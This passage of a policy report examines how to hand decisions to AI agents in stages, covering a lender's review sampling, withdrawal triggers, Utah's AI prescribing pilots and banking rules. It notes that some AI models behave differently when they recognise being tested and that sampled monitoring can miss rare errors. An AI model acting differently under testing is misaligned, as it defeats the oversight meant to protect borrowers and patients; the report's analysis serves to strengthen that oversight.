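max(x, 1 − x) > V(x).

When the system gave a statement an 81% chance of being true, people who saw this figure were right about 79% of the time, slightly less often than the system alone. When it gave 57%, people were right about 64% of the time. The best policy was to let the system decide alone when the probability was below 33% or above 69%, and to have people decide the rest with the probability shown.

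People who weighed the probability properly could not do worse than the system, because they could always follow it. These participants did worse mainly because they trusted their own judgement too much. Of the statements they called certainly false, 29% were true. They also spent about 40% less time on statements when the system was certain than when it was undecided.

In the second stage, Agarwal and colleagues used the function to predict the accuracy of five policies, then tested the policies on about 2,000 new participants. Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the measured accuracy. The table also shows the accuracy of the AI system alone.

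| Policy | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| People decide without seeing the probability | 68.9% |
| People decide after seeing it | 72.3% |
| People see only one of three levels, like a traffic light | 72.5% |
| The AI system decides everything | 73.3% |
| The system decides confident cases, people decide the rest unaided | 74.7% |
| The system decides confident cases, people see the probability for the rest | 74.9% |

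Dividing the cases helped more than showing people the answers. On the uncertain cases, seeing the probability added only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance.

Better AI systems leave people less to contribute. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the effect of using GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, with web access. The model alone classified 86.4% of statements correctly. They predicted that accuracy would fall to 83.0% if people made every decision after seeing the model's answer. The best division of cases between people and the model gave people 13.9% and raised predicted accuracy to only 86.7%. They recruited no new participants for this estimate, so the predictions assume that people would respond to the newer model's probabilities as they did to the old ones.

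The participants were not specialists, and every mistake counted the same, so a lender can't assume that its officers would do worse than a confident agent, particularly on forged invoices. But it can estimate the same function from its approval stage if a third party judges the officers' final decisions in each confidence band. In the first band of the silent trial, the agent made 6 serious errors in 3,000 cases. Officers who catch 40% of errors would prevent 2.4 of them. If they turned more than about 1 in 1,250 correct proposals into a serious error, their approval would add more serious errors than it prevented.

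### Reviewing every case, then a sample

After release, officers should at first review every decision the agent makes alone. Delaying payment, for example by 24 hours, would let an officer who spots a forged invoice the next morning stop the money before it goes out. In the first months, the lender could also release only half of the eligible applications, chosen at random. This would halve the possible damage and let the lender fairly compare repayments on these loans with repayments on those that officers still approve.

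Reviewing every decision takes as much work as the approval stage, so the lender will eventually want to review only a sample. A sample can measure how often common errors occur, but it can easily miss rare ones. Suppose 10,000 decisions contain 10 serious errors and officers review a random 10%. They will find one error on average, but each error has a 90% chance of being missed, so the chance of missing all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, they would have to review about 26% of the decisions.

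The lender can catch more errors by reviewing a larger share of risky decisions. Suppose 2,000 of the decisions have a warning sign, such as a new supplier or a confidence score just above the threshold, and these 2,000 contain 8 of the 10 errors. With the same 1,000 reviews, officers read 800 of these decisions and 200 of the other 8,000. The chance of missing every error falls to 0.6^8 × 0.975^2, or 1.6%, and the average number of errors found rises to 3.25.

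This depends on the warning signs being right. If all ten errors are among the 8,000 ordinary decisions, the same plan has a 78% chance of missing them all, which is much worse than a simple random sample. Some reviews should therefore always go to cases that look safe.

Error rates calculated from a weighted sample also need a correction. Officers read 40% of the risky decisions and 2.5% of the others, so each error they find represents 2.5 errors among the risky decisions or 40 among the others. If the warning signs work, dividing the errors found by the 1,000 files read would make the agent look worse than it is.

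Gibbs and colleagues use the same weighting in a method that adjusts its own confidence threshold. Officers review every case below the threshold and a random share of the rest. An error found in a random check raises the threshold, so officers see more cases, while an error found in the ordinary review lowers it slightly. If officers randomly check 10% of the remaining cases and aim to let no more than 10% of errors go unreviewed, an error found in a random check moves the threshold 80 times as far as one found in the ordinary review, because it probably represents about nine others that nobody saw.

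Unusually, the guarantee needs no assumption about the cases, which may change in any way over time. But it works well only when errors are common, as Gibbs and colleagues acknowledge. If each adjustment is small enough to keep the threshold steady (a step size of 0.01 in their formula), it takes 2,200 errors to guarantee that the share that escape is within 5 percentage points of the target. The lender's silent trial had only 64 serious errors. The method therefore suits frequent, minor mistakes better than rare disasters. The proof also assumes that reviewers correct every error they see.

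### Triggers for taking cases back

Before releasing cases to the agent, the lender should write down what will make it withdraw the agent's authority. Otherwise, a manager who has promised savings can easily find a reason to wait for more data after a bad month.

| Trigger | Response |
| --- | --- |
| The agent pays out on forged documents, or a hard stop fails | Stop releasing that kind of case at once and re-read similar recent decisions |
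| Three serious errors in a month among 300 reviewed decisions | Return the whole band to the approval stage |
| The share of escalations or the mix of applicants moves outside its usual range | Review every case until somebody finds the reason |
| Officers catch too few planted errors | Stop any promotion, because the review results are unreliable |

The second trigger is a compromise between false alarms and missed deterioration. An agent with a true serious error rate of 0.2% has a 2.3% chance of setting it off in any month, or about 24% over a year. If the agent's error rate rises to 1%, the trigger has a 58% chance of catching the change in the first month. A limit of two errors instead of three would catch it more often, but a good agent would probably lose its authority at least once a year. The trigger is almost useless under sample review. If officers read only 30 of the 300 decisions,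 they will find three errors from an agent with a 1% error rate in about one month in 300. The lender then has to add up results over many months, or return to full review after a single serious error.

Weber and Taneja would take authority away automatically, while PagerDuty leaves the decision to its engineering managers. An automatic pause seems better for the lender. A false alarm sends 300 cases a month back to officers, which costs at most $6,000, while an agent with a 1% error rate loses about $12,000 a month. After the pause, people can decide when to release the cases to the agent again. This works only if the lender keeps enough trained officers to review the 300 cases, which take 50 hours a month at 10 minutes a file.

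When officers withdraw cases from the agent, they should also review earlier decisions that the same fault may have affected. If they discover in June that the agent misreads a new type of bank statement, they need to find every earlier decision that relied on one and write to the customers it wrongly refused.

The third trigger checks for drift, a gradual change in the cases or in the agent. It gives an early warning because nobody has to know the right answers first. If 60% of 500 monthly applications usually clear the confidence threshold, chance alone will move that figure by about four points either way, so a fall to 50% would be a real change. This check misses some drift. In a recession, the applications may look the same while more borrowers default, and the change will show only in the repayments.

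Averages can also hide drift. When Weber and Taneja moved their pilot system to a new topic, its average score slipped only from 0.957 to 0.930, but its score for giving a clear next step fell to 0.770. They suggest three possible causes for such a drop, each with a different remedy. If the experts have changed their methods, the system needs new examples. If the agent has got worse, the operator should restore the earlier version and review more often. If the standard of judgement has changed, the old results need rescoring.

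### Promotion by correction rate

Weber and Taneja's promotion rule divides the agent's outputs into windows of equal size and compares the share that people corrected in each. To qualify for promotion, the agent must have a correction rate that is lower than it was three windows earlier and no higher than a fixed limit. If the organisation has an automatic quality score, enough outputs must also pass it. Weber and Taneja leave the numbers open, so to test the rule with simple arithmetic, suppose each window has 100 decisions and the limit is 2%.

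A perfect agent could never be promoted under this rule, because its correction rate is zero in every window and can't fall. An agent that stays at a correction rate of 2% isn't improving, but it has a 36% chance of meeting both conditions in any given window, and it gets another chance in the next.

Tired reviewers make promotion more likely because they catch fewer of the agent's errors. As an earlier example showed, this alone can lower corrections from 2% to 0.8% of cases. If that happens over three windows, the chance of meeting both conditions rises to 65%. The person who authorises the promotion could stop it, but would need evidence other than the correction rate.

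The correction rate is a poor guide to when an agent should be demoted. Once the agent decides alone, people correct it only when they happen to notice a mistake, so the rate falls however badly the agent performs. PagerDuty notes that it similarly loses its approval figures for any group of changes it releases from full review. It plans to use later repairs, failures and sampled reviews instead, and suggests returning a group to full review from time to time.

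The lender could keep separate promotions for each kind of work but replace the formula. It would estimate the true error rate by correcting for the catch rate, require the upper limit on that estimate to be low enough, and count serious errors separately. It would not require improvement, since an agent may already be good enough.

### What to repeat after a change

A new version of the agent may behave differently on the cases the lender has already released. Regulators have rules for some changes, but the lender needs to know how each change affects its evidence.

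| What changed | What the lender should repeat |
| --- | --- |
| The model | Old files, known serious errors, confidence bands and a new silent trial |
| The written instructions | The same, with a shorter silent trial if few decisions change |
| A tool or source of data | Cases that depend on it, including ones where the data arrive late or not at all, and every hard stop |
| Only the threshold or value limit | Evidence for the newly released cases |
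| The lender's own lending policy | The right answers for old files, then the agent's score against them |

Reusing old files makes re-testing much cheaper. If a new model reaches the same decision as the old one on 4,800 of the 5,000 silent-trial files, the third party's verdicts on those files still apply. Only the other 200 need new verdicts, which cost $4,000 instead of the $100,000 for all 5,000.

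The lender still can't reuse the old confidence bands. The new model may make the same decisions but assign high confidence to different cases, and DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found large differences even between models from one family. The lender has to rank all 5,000 files again and count the serious errors in each new band.

Like the retrained kidney model, the new version needs a silent trial on fresh cases while the old one keeps deciding. If it handles 600 cases in the confident band without a serious error, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its serious error rate in that band at 0.5%. At 300 such cases a month, that takes two months. The lender should keep the old version ready to use after the trial, in case the new one fails.

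### What a good record cannot rule out

A good trial record is evidence only about the kinds of case in the trial. Suppose bakeries start selling vouchers online for bread they will bake later. The agent may count the money as ordinary sales and approve a loan with high confidence, because it detects nothing unusual in the file. A confidence threshold offers little protection against mistakes like this. Once an officer notices a source of income that was absent from the trial, the lender can add a hard stop for it.

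People also learn what gets approved. A broker who sends in dozens of applications may notice that files with a tidy cash-flow summary are approved within minutes, and start writing such summaries for weak businesses. Fraudsters have the most to gain from the confident band, because nobody reads those files before the money goes out. In the silent trial, that band had 6 serious errors in 3,000 cases. Adding 30 fraudulent approvals would raise its error rate from 0.2% to about 1.2%, even though the agent would be as accurate as before on all other applications. The lender should keep its thresholds secret and watch for brokers whose approval rate suddenly climbs.

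Some AI models also behave differently when they recognise they are being tested, so good results on simulated or planted cases may not carry over to real ones. Random checks on real decisions are harder for both the agent and the broker to anticipate, provided the lender chooses the files only after the agent has decided.

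## Utah's AI prescribing pilots

Probations of this kind are already under way in Utah with real patients. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can adjust how an existing rule applies to one AI product for a limited, supervised period, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. In the three best-documented prescribing pilots, Doctronic's system renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, Legion Health's renews psychiatric medicines, and Nolla Health's issues first prescriptions for acne. Doctronic's pilot is the oldest, and the state has published the agreement behind it, some results, and its own side of a dispute with doctors.

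### What Doctronic's system may do

Under the agreement with the Utah Department of Commerce, the system may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days and send it directly to a pharmacy. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system compares the details with dispensing records held by the Surescripts network and sends the case to a doctor if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose. It then asks whether the drug is working and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that an AI system issued the renewal and can refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors.

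The state's licensing division promises not to treat these renewals as unlawful conduct. It also promises not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal and relying on the system, if the doctor has no direct contact with the patient. So once the approval stage ends, a prescription can carry the name of a doctor who never considered the case.

Doctronic's main evidence before the pilot was a study of 500 urgent-care consultations. Its proposal cites the study, which two of the company's founders co-wrote. The system's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, and its leading diagnosis matched in 81%. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), these results impressed Utah's Department of Commerce. But urgent-care patients usually have new problems, whereas renewing a prescription requires judging whether an existing treatment is still right.

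A silent trial could have tested this, but the agreement doesn't include one. Doctronic already had more than 100 doctors in Utah seeing patients by video. Patients who asked those doctors for a refill could also have answered the system's questions, and the doctors could have decided without seeing its recommendation.

### The first 250 patients

The agreement sets a single total of 250 patients for the first phase. Becker's Hospital Review incorrectly reported it as 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, which would have required at least 2,250 reviews, since the drug list has at least nine classes. Under the agreement, some classes will have very few patients. If 1 patient in 50 asks for a blood thinner such as apixaban, physicians will have approved renewals for about five such patients before the system starts renewing these drugs on its own.

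Accounts of the second phase also differ. Fierce Healthcare reported that the company would sample 10% of cases, but the agreement requires physicians to review every decision for the next 1,000 patients after the system issues it. A 10% sample would miss most of the wrong renewals. The office's director can amend the plan in writing, so the review requirement may have changed.

The agreement lists measures, such as the share of requests that the system approves and how often physicians agree with it, but doesn't set a score that the system must reach to pass either phase. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) adds only that the system must show consistent safety before it moves on. Without a required score, the state can advance the system on a result that it might have called inadequate beforehand.

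The monthly reports are better designed. Doctronic must give separate agreement rates for the requests its system accepted and the ones it denied, so a large number of easy renewals can't hide poor decisions on the rest. It must also report complaints and any harm it learns about. But a patient who comes to harm may go to a hospital where the staff have never heard of Doctronic, and the plan doesn't assign anyone to look for such patients.

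Doctronic or the state office can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, but the agreement doesn't specify how many wrong renewals, or what kind, would send the system back to full review. It also doesn't require the system to stay on one version. The plan calls for clinical outcomes to feed back into the system's training, so results collected over several months may combine more than one version.

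### Results from the first five months

The state released the first results in May 2026. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, before renewing the other 9%. They considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

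If "overly cautious" means that the physician would have renewed the prescription straight away, these percentages imply the following for every 1,000 requests:

| System's decision | Physician would renew | Physician would not renew yet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recommend renewal (720) | 655 | 65 |
| Escalate (280) | 87 | 193 |

The first physician therefore agreed with the system on 848 requests, or 85%, and Cohen's kappa is about 0.61. The system did worst on the 258 requests that a physician would not have renewed yet, recommending renewal for 65 of them, or a quarter. The 91% figure obscures this because most requests were suitable for renewal. Not all 65 were errors, since a physician who asks for a blood test may just be careful, but wrong renewals are most likely in this group.

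Fierce Healthcare also reports a higher agreement figure: in 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one of two physicians considered renewal appropriate. The second physician reviewed only the cases in which the first had asked for more information, so the second review could only raise the figure. If the second physician had approved half of these cases at random, agreement would still have risen from 91% to about 95.5%.

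If the second physician had instead read every recommended renewal, she might also have agreed with 91% of them. She accepted 6 of the 9 in every 100 that the first physician questioned, so she would have accepted 85 of the other 91. Of every 100 renewals, 85 would then have been accepted by both physicians, 12 by only one of them, and 3 by neither. In this example, 97% is the most favourable of three possible figures, because it counts every renewal that at least one physician accepted. The figure would be 91% for either physician alone, and 85% if both had to accept.

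The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, reports that clinicians agree with the system as often as they agree with each other. Comparing those two rates is a fairer test than requiring a fixed percentage of agreement, but the slides don't include the numbers or the method. Second opinions on disputed cases can't fairly measure how often clinicians agree with each other, because they leave out every case the first physician readily accepted. If both physicians saw the system's recommendation, it may also have made them more likely to give the same answer.

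The number of cases behind the percentages is unclear. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The approval stage is meant to cover 250 patients, though one patient can make several requests. If there were 250 requests, the 91% would be based on 180 recommended renewals, with a 95% confidence interval of about 86% to 94%. Even if none of those 180 contained a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could be as high as 1.7%.

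The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, so they were not independent of the vendor. They also reviewed recommendations the system had already made, which can lead to automation bias. The agreement doesn't provide for planted errors to test whether reviewers catch mistakes.

Other evidence is mildly reassuring. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents from the company or the public. Doctronic had used a published method to rate each disagreement between its system and a physician, and it rated none above "minor-to-moderate risk", but these ratings can't reveal errors that the physician also missed. An outside team that attacked the system to test it found possible weaknesses, though the office concluded that the safeguards made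 harm to typical users unlikely. The office also acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefits yet.

After the findings about overcaution, Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests. The state wrote that it was not rushing to see overcaution fall. To approve more without adding mistakes, the system would have to distinguish the 87 unnecessary escalations in the table from the 193 appropriate ones. If Doctronic loosened the criteria, some of the 193 would probably be approved as well. The 91% would be little evidence about the newly approved cases, because physicians reached that figure on the easier requests the system already recommended.

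### Legion and Nolla

Legion's stages resemble Doctronic's, but the state set pass marks for Legion's. Nolla's pilot moves faster and covers a different kind of decision. The figures for Legion come from the Utah Department of Commerce, and those for Nolla from ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
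| What the system decides | Renewals of about 190 drugs | Renewals of psychiatric medicines, such as common antidepressants | First prescriptions and refills of acne treatments for the skin |
| Physicians approve first | 250 patients | 250 requests | 100 patients |
| Physicians review afterwards | 1,000 patients | 1,000 requests | 500 patients, with daily reviews |
| Later review | 5–10% of renewals each month | A random sample each month | A sample each week |
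| Agreement needed to advance | No figure in the agreement | More than 98%, then more than 99% | No figure reported |

Doctronic's system would have failed Legion's first gate on either the 91% or the 97% figure. The state has published no comparable results for Legion's system, so this doesn't show that Legion's is better. Legion's system is easier to test because it covers a narrower range of drugs, so each should appear more often in the first 250 requests. Its hard stops are also specific to psychiatric patients. The system must hand over a case if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, or if the patient asks for a person.

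Legion's pass marks are still open to interpretation because the state's published summary doesn't define agreement. Suppose a first physician agrees with 95% of Legion's decisions. If second physicians review only the disagreements and side with the system in two-thirds of cases, as they did for Doctronic, agreement rises to 98.3% and the system passes. The state should decide in advance whether second opinions count.

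Nolla's task is harder in one respect. A renewal starts from a decision a doctor has already made, but Nolla's system has to judge the skin problem itself, from photographs of the face and answers to set questions. To limit possible harm, the system can choose only from treatments the company has approved beforehand. The pilot excludes severe acne and oral medicines. A wrong cream is usually easier to stop and less harmful than a wrong blood thinner, so a shorter approval stage is defensible. But even if the system made no errors with 100 patients, its true error rate could still be 3%.

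ASCO AI in Oncology also reports Nolla's claim that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. The article doesn't give the number of cases or identify the clinicians. Zaid Fadul, one of the physicians overseeing the pilot, is also the company's chief medical adviser. As with Doctronic, people with a stake in the result help produce the evidence for giving the system more autonomy.

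### The licensing board's objections

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter calling for Doctronic's pilot to stop immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had heard about the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that each refill requires a clinical judgement about dose, side effects and drug interactions, and that patients who keep renewing without that judgement may spend months or years on outdated treatment.

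The state refused the next day. It replied that a licensed physician still approved every renewal, that medical specialists had examined the plan, and that the office could change or cancel the pilot if the system missed its safety benchmarks. It also accused the members of bypassing the public meetings law by sending a joint letter.

The state's first point was a good reason not to stop the pilot in April, provided that the physicians were checking properly, because suspension would have ended evidence collection at the stage when patients had the most protection. But the board's objection applies mostly to the later phases, and in its reply the state gave no figure that the system must reach before its decisions no longer need physicians' approval.

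The board's complaint about consultation is harder to answer. The plan the state signed in October 2025 promised to share results with the board and described the pilot as a chance for the board to learn, so the board should have known about the pilot before the first patient did. The state has since moved towards the board's position. It formed a joint working group with the board, and members of its Clinical AI Advisory Network now review proposals and help write standards of evidence.

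Other medical critics have focused on what happens after the approval stage. The American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, wrote to the board in June to urge it to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. Public Citizen is concerned that human review in such pilots becomes occasional instead of continuous, and cites papers by Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, and by Sara Gerke and colleagues in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Review would become less frequent under any probation an agent can pass, but the criticism is more serious for Doctronic's pilot than for Legion's because Doctronic's agreement allows the change without a stated pass mark.

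Gerke has also questioned whether federal law allows such pilots at all, since a state can waive only its own rules.

Mello's main concerns are liability and "scope creep". She argues that the contract leaves Doctronic's responsibility for injuries unclear, and in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* she adds that courts have hardly begun to deal with such claims. She accepts that most drugs on the list are low-risk, but worries that people approve a limited use of AI and soon end up with a much broader one than they intended.

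Utah's record gives some support to this. Within nine months of announcing a pilot for renewals, the state had allowed an AI system to issue first prescriptions. It has about 40 more proposals to evaluate, and Doctronic hopes to add injectable drugs once its system has proved safe. Expansion is reasonable if each new use has to pass its own tests, but good results with blood-pressure tablets could make regulators less demanding about insulin. So far, the state has also been willing to reduce the scope of the pilot. According to its slides, it removed one drug from Doctronic's list and changed the company's terms to clarify liability. Mello now belongs to the state's advisory group.

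### Is an ordinary refill any safer?

The board's letter assumes that doctors reassess patients before they renew a prescription. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) argues that many renewals get much less attention in practice. It was responding to critics who wanted Doctronic's system to have access to each patient's full health record.

The memorandum agrees with critics that a full medical record may show things that Surescripts' list of collected drugs does not, such as failing kidneys, a recent pregnancy or a hospital doctor's decision to stop the drug. But it notes that a doctor covering for a colleague may already work through a queue of renewal requests with little review of each patient's recent tests, and that telehealth doctors often have no earlier records. A Utah pharmacist can also dispense an emergency refill, for 30 days or the amount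 last dispensed, without the prescriber's permission. A strict rule for Doctronic would therefore demand more of an AI system than of several existing services.

Real refill practice is a fair standard, but the memorandum compares the information people have, not how often they make mistakes. According to the memorandum, there is little national data on how carefully clinicians review renewals, and it gives no error rate for ordinary refills in Utah. A direct comparison would send the same requests to Doctronic's system and an ordinary clinic, then ask independent physicians to judge both decisions without knowing their source.

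The memorandum also acknowledges that its examples differ from Doctronic's pilot. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know them. Emergency doctors also tend to prescribe for short-term problems, whereas Doctronic's patients have long-term conditions, for which changes in test results over time matter most.

The office considered leaving the rules alone. It also considered requiring access to the patient's record or a free video visit before any renewal. It decided instead to require Doctronic to recommend one of these two steps and record why a patient declined both. It chose this option partly because about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider and a strict rule might exclude the people the pilot could help most.

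The office's safety argument for this choice is weaker. It claims that the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, so full records would add little protection. Yet in the same memorandum, it notes that kidney tests are relevant to metformin, a diabetes drug on the list. It also proposes that Doctronic have recent test results on file for patients who take chlorthalidone, which treats high blood pressure, or any of three drugs that prevent blood clots. If those patients need tests, full records would be useful for them.

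The proposed rules for these drugs are nevertheless the best part of the memorandum. Before each renewal of apixaban, the system would ask about black stools, unusual bruising, other signs of bleeding and recent or planned surgery. If the patient answered yes to any of these, the system would send the case to a physician. The first renewal would last only 30 days, and the patient would have to see a physician after about 90. The office also wanted to remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and to forbid the system from renewing short courses of steroids on its own.

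These rules followed public criticism from members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards. The first approval stage was already running by then. That stage might have taken many months to reveal a bleeding risk that a pharmacist could spot from the drug list. Expert review before launch and testing on live cases find different problems, which is another reason to involve the boards early.

The office also proposed deleting a clause in Doctronic's terms of service stating that the company could not be liable for malpractice. The terms also limited a claim to the greater of $200 or six months' fees, and the office wanted to lift that limit for renewal decisions. These clauses could have made it hard for an injured patient to use the right to sue that the agreement was supposed to preserve.

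### When the first year ends

Doctronic's pilot was still at the approval stage in August 2026, seven months after the state announced it. The office told Fierce Healthcare that it had started an independent review, which its slides describe as a third-party check of the data Doctronic reported. In October, the state announced more outside evaluation (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). A few days later, Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on.

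If outside evaluators only confirm that Doctronic counted its physicians' answers correctly, the 91% will be more trustworthy as a count but no better as a measure of safety. They could learn much more by judging a random sample of all requests without seeing the AI's or the physician's decision.

The agreement runs for 12 months from 24 October 2025, when the last party signed it, to 24 October 2026, although the system went live only around the turn of the year. Doctronic could ask for one extension of up to a year, but had to do so at least 30 days before the agreement ends, and the office must decide before that end date. If the office refuses an extension, the licensing division can again take action against renewals that the system authorises.

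An extension might be too short to complete the second phase. If the approval stage was still running in August because the system had not reached 250 patients, it was handling at most about 36 new patients a month. At that rate, the next 1,000 patients would take more than two years. The pace could rise once patients no longer have to wait for a physician's approval, and the state may have kept the system at the first stage for other reasons. But if few people use it, the state will have to extend the pilot further or accept less evidence.

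If the agreement ends in October, Doctronic has 30 days to submit a final report. The report must describe how people used the system and list any harm, complaints and legal action, but Doctronic does not have to find out what happened to patients who renewed a drug and never contacted the company again.

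## What regulators require and who signs off

Utah allowed Doctronic's pilot by changing how its rules applied to that one company. Most organisations that want an agent to decide alone have no such agreement, so they have to work out which general rules apply. In finance, they can often go ahead without anyone's permission and explain themselves later if an examiner asks. None of the main sets of rules contains a general pass mark like Legion's 98% over 250 requests.

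| Rules | Evidence before the agent decides alone | Who judges it | Duties afterwards | Pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US guidance on bank models | Validation, usually before first use, but the guidance excludes AI agents | The bank, then its examiners | Monitoring and checks against outcomes | None |
| US examiners' framework for AI in banks | Nothing compulsory, though examiners may ask about tests and human oversight | Examiners | Nothing compulsory, though examiners may ask about monitoring, shutdown and compensation | None |
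| UK financial rules | The firm's own tests, with the regulator's help if it joins a testing scheme | The firm, under supervision | Monitoring and reports of major incidents | None |
| Singapore's AI guidelines, from 2027 | Risk assessment and testing in proportion to the risk | The institution, under supervision | Monitoring and control of changes | None |
| EU AI Act, for credit scoring of individuals, from December 2027 | Tests against thresholds set in advance, and a design that lets people intervene | Usually the developer | Logs, monitoring and reports of serious incidents | The developer sets it |
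| US medical device law | Evidence that the device is safe and effective, if it needs review | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Reports of serious harm, and review of major changes | Varies by product |
| California's law on AI in health insurance | None is enough to let an AI system deny care alone | A licensed clinician, case by case | Periodic review of the system | None |

### American banks

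From 2011, US banks tested their models under SR 11-7, a letter issued by the Federal Reserve. On 17 April 2026, the three federal banking regulators issued new guidance, which the Federal Reserve published as *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. It replaced SR 11-7 and other documents.

The new guidance describes something close to the early stages of a probation. A bank generally validates a model before first using it, which includes checking the design and comparing the model's outputs with real outcomes. If an urgent business need forces an earlier start, the bank should consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. Independent experts with enough influence to force changes should challenge the model, and the bank should validate models it buys from vendors too. A silent trial could supply much of the evidence needed for validation.

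But the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, and leaves banks to choose their own controls for it. The regulators also expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The lender in the running example would lend only $1.5 billion a year even if it approved every application at the maximum of $250,000. Regulators won't criticize a bank just for ignoring the guidance, but they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law.

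The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. Its bulletin on the new guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew the OCC's 1997 instructions on examining credit-scoring models. For the next six months, banks had federal guidance on validating an ordinary statistical credit score, but it did not cover an agent that could pay out the loan.

The OCC partly filled this gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners. The OCC calls AI "Super Intelligence", the term federal agencies now use. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), the framework sorts uses of AI into four tiers by factors such as how much harm a mistake could do, how easily the bank could reverse it and how far the system acts alone. A simple program that can move money may therefore rank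 as higher risk than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

The Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the OCC's examples put real-time credit decisions in the highest tier and AI-assisted underwriting one tier below. The lender's agent might therefore move up a tier when officers stop approving its decisions.

Much of the OCC's framework concerns problems that a probation should already have exposed. Examiners may ask whether reviewers have the knowledge, time and authority to reject a decision, and the OCC warns that approving large numbers of cases can weaken oversight. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) adds that a single validation may not be enough for a system that changes when a supplier updates the model or someone edits the instructions. After release, a bank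 should consider keeping records detailed enough to reconstruct an agent's actions and having a procedure for reversing harmful ones, according to The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*. If the agent has harmed customers, the bank may need to find everyone affected and have someone independent check that it has remedied the harm.

The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. An examiner could ask the lender why it chose a gate of 250 cases, but the framework doesn't give a better number. The lender's best defence would be to show the calculation it used, with the costs of passing a poor agent and failing a good one written down before the trial.

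Examiners had begun asking such questions before the framework appeared. In June, CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported that they were asking how banks used AI in lending and whether they could switch it off. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reported that by October they were also asking what limits banks placed on agents, who approved the agents' actions and whether anyone could audit them. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, but the questions match the published framework. A lender could answer most of them from a good probation log.

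Regulators are still working out how to treat trials. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which supervises many smaller banks, asked in a separate request for comments how examiners could tell controlled experiments from unsafe adoption. Written gates, spending limits and triggers for withdrawing authority would be useful signs of a controlled experiment, because an examiner can check whether the bank followed them.

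A bank answers to its regulator for mistakes made by a vendor's agent, even if the vendor built its product on another company's model and the bank has no contract with that company. The bank can negotiate for the vendor to repay its losses, but it can't transfer the duties it owes its customers.

### Reasons for refusing credit

US lenders also have to explain refusals under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its main rule, Regulation B, which cover business loans as well as personal ones. If the bakery has annual revenue of $1 million or less, the lender generally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the owner its decision. If it refuses, it must give its main reasons or tell the owner that she can ask for them. A reason such as "One hotel buys much of your bread, and its contract ends in eight months" is probably specific enough, but a vague reference to internal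 standards is not.

The duty is the same whether an officer or an agent makes the decision, and the OCC's framework treats the ability to support such a notice as part of a system's explainability. But a language model can write a clear, specific reason that had little to do with its decision. The rule sets no test for this, but the lender can devise one during the silent trial, when no applicant receives the agent's reasons. It takes a sample of the agent's refusals, changes a copy of each file so that the stated reason no longer applies, and runs the agent again. If the agent still refuses the bakery when the copy shows the hotel's contract running five years longer, the notice would have named the wrong reason or left out another one that mattered.

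### Testing schemes and guidelines in Britain and Singapore

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) helps selected firms test AI in live use through its AI Live Testing scheme. The FCA (2026) chose eight firms for the second group, including Barclays, Experian and UBS. Their projects include payments by AI agents and the detection of money laundering. The FCA and its technical partner, the testing company Advai, advise the firms on managing risks and monitoring the systems. This group began testing in April 2026, and the FCA plans to publish an evaluation in early 2027.

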